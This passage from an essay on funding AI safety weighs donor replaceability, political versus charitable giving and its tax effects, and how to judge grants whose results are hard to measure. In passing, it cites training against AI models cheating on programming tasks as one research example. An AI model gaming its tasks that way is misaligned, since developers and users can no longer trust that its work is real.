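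The test for replaceability also helps here. If a result would improve a company's product, the company has a reason to pay for it, so a donor's money adds less research and carries more risk of speeding up capabilities. Better training against cheating on programming tasks is an example. An outside check of a company's safety claims is less likely to have either problem. The test can miss some capabilities risks, because a benchmark built to warn the public can also show developers what to improve, even though a company might not have paid for it.

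### Should small donors turn to politics?

*Where I Am Donating in 2025* argues that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. Its author wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. Small gifts can be especially valuable in politics. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists American nonprofits that can lobby more freely than charities. One of them welcomed gifts of any amount because they would show broad support. American law also caps what each person can give directly to a candidate, so a billionaire can't simply replace a small donor's contribution.

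Tax deductions, however, favor gifts to charity over political gifts. A commenter on Kaufman's post says that Americans in the top tax bracket save 35 cents in tax for each dollar they give to charity, but nothing on gifts to candidates or most lobbying groups. Giving $50,000 to a charity can therefore cost such a donor $32,500, so a political gift has to do about 1.54 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Todd's guess that neglected groups faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high suggests that some could do that much good, but he was describing 2024 and not all of those groups were political.

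Some political groups now have rich backers. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so another $50,000 there would make about as little difference as it would at MATS. The same isn't true of groups that want to stop AI development, and one commenter on Kaufman's post doubted that Anthropic's listing would help them.

When such a group is short of money, each gift to it has a larger effect, whether good or bad. That makes these groups very attractive to donors who think a ban would prevent a catastrophe, but a lack of money is not enough reason to give for donors who think a ban would leave the most reckless developers in front. Donors who can't decide may do better to fund a study that both sides would have to take seriously, and some of those studies need compute.

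Even donors who agree on the aim may struggle to choose a group. A reader of the list of lobbying organisations complained that it was hard to tell which needed money most and which were best at advocacy.

### What if nobody can measure the result?

Technical research is hard to judge too, because nobody can observe the disaster that a safety study prevented. *Our grantmaking process* describes how one grantmaking fund deals with this. The fund asks what an organisation would do with more money rather than how well its past spending worked. It accepts a high risk of failure when success could be very valuable, much as an investor in new companies does.

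Donors can use this approach to justify almost any grant if nobody checks their forecasts. Suppose each grant has a one in ten chance of doing a great deal of good and otherwise does none. A donor who makes ten grants still has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no success, so a good judge of projects will often look no better than a bad one. A fund that has made several hundred grants can learn much more from its record if it wrote down its forecasts beforehand.

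Small donors can still ask a researcher which decision an experiment might change, who would make that decision, and what will happen if the money doesn't come. A year later, they can find out whether the project ran and whether anyone used the result. These checks don't give a figure for lives saved per dollar, but they would have answered much of the forum poster's complaint that people approve expensive experiments without asking what they are for.
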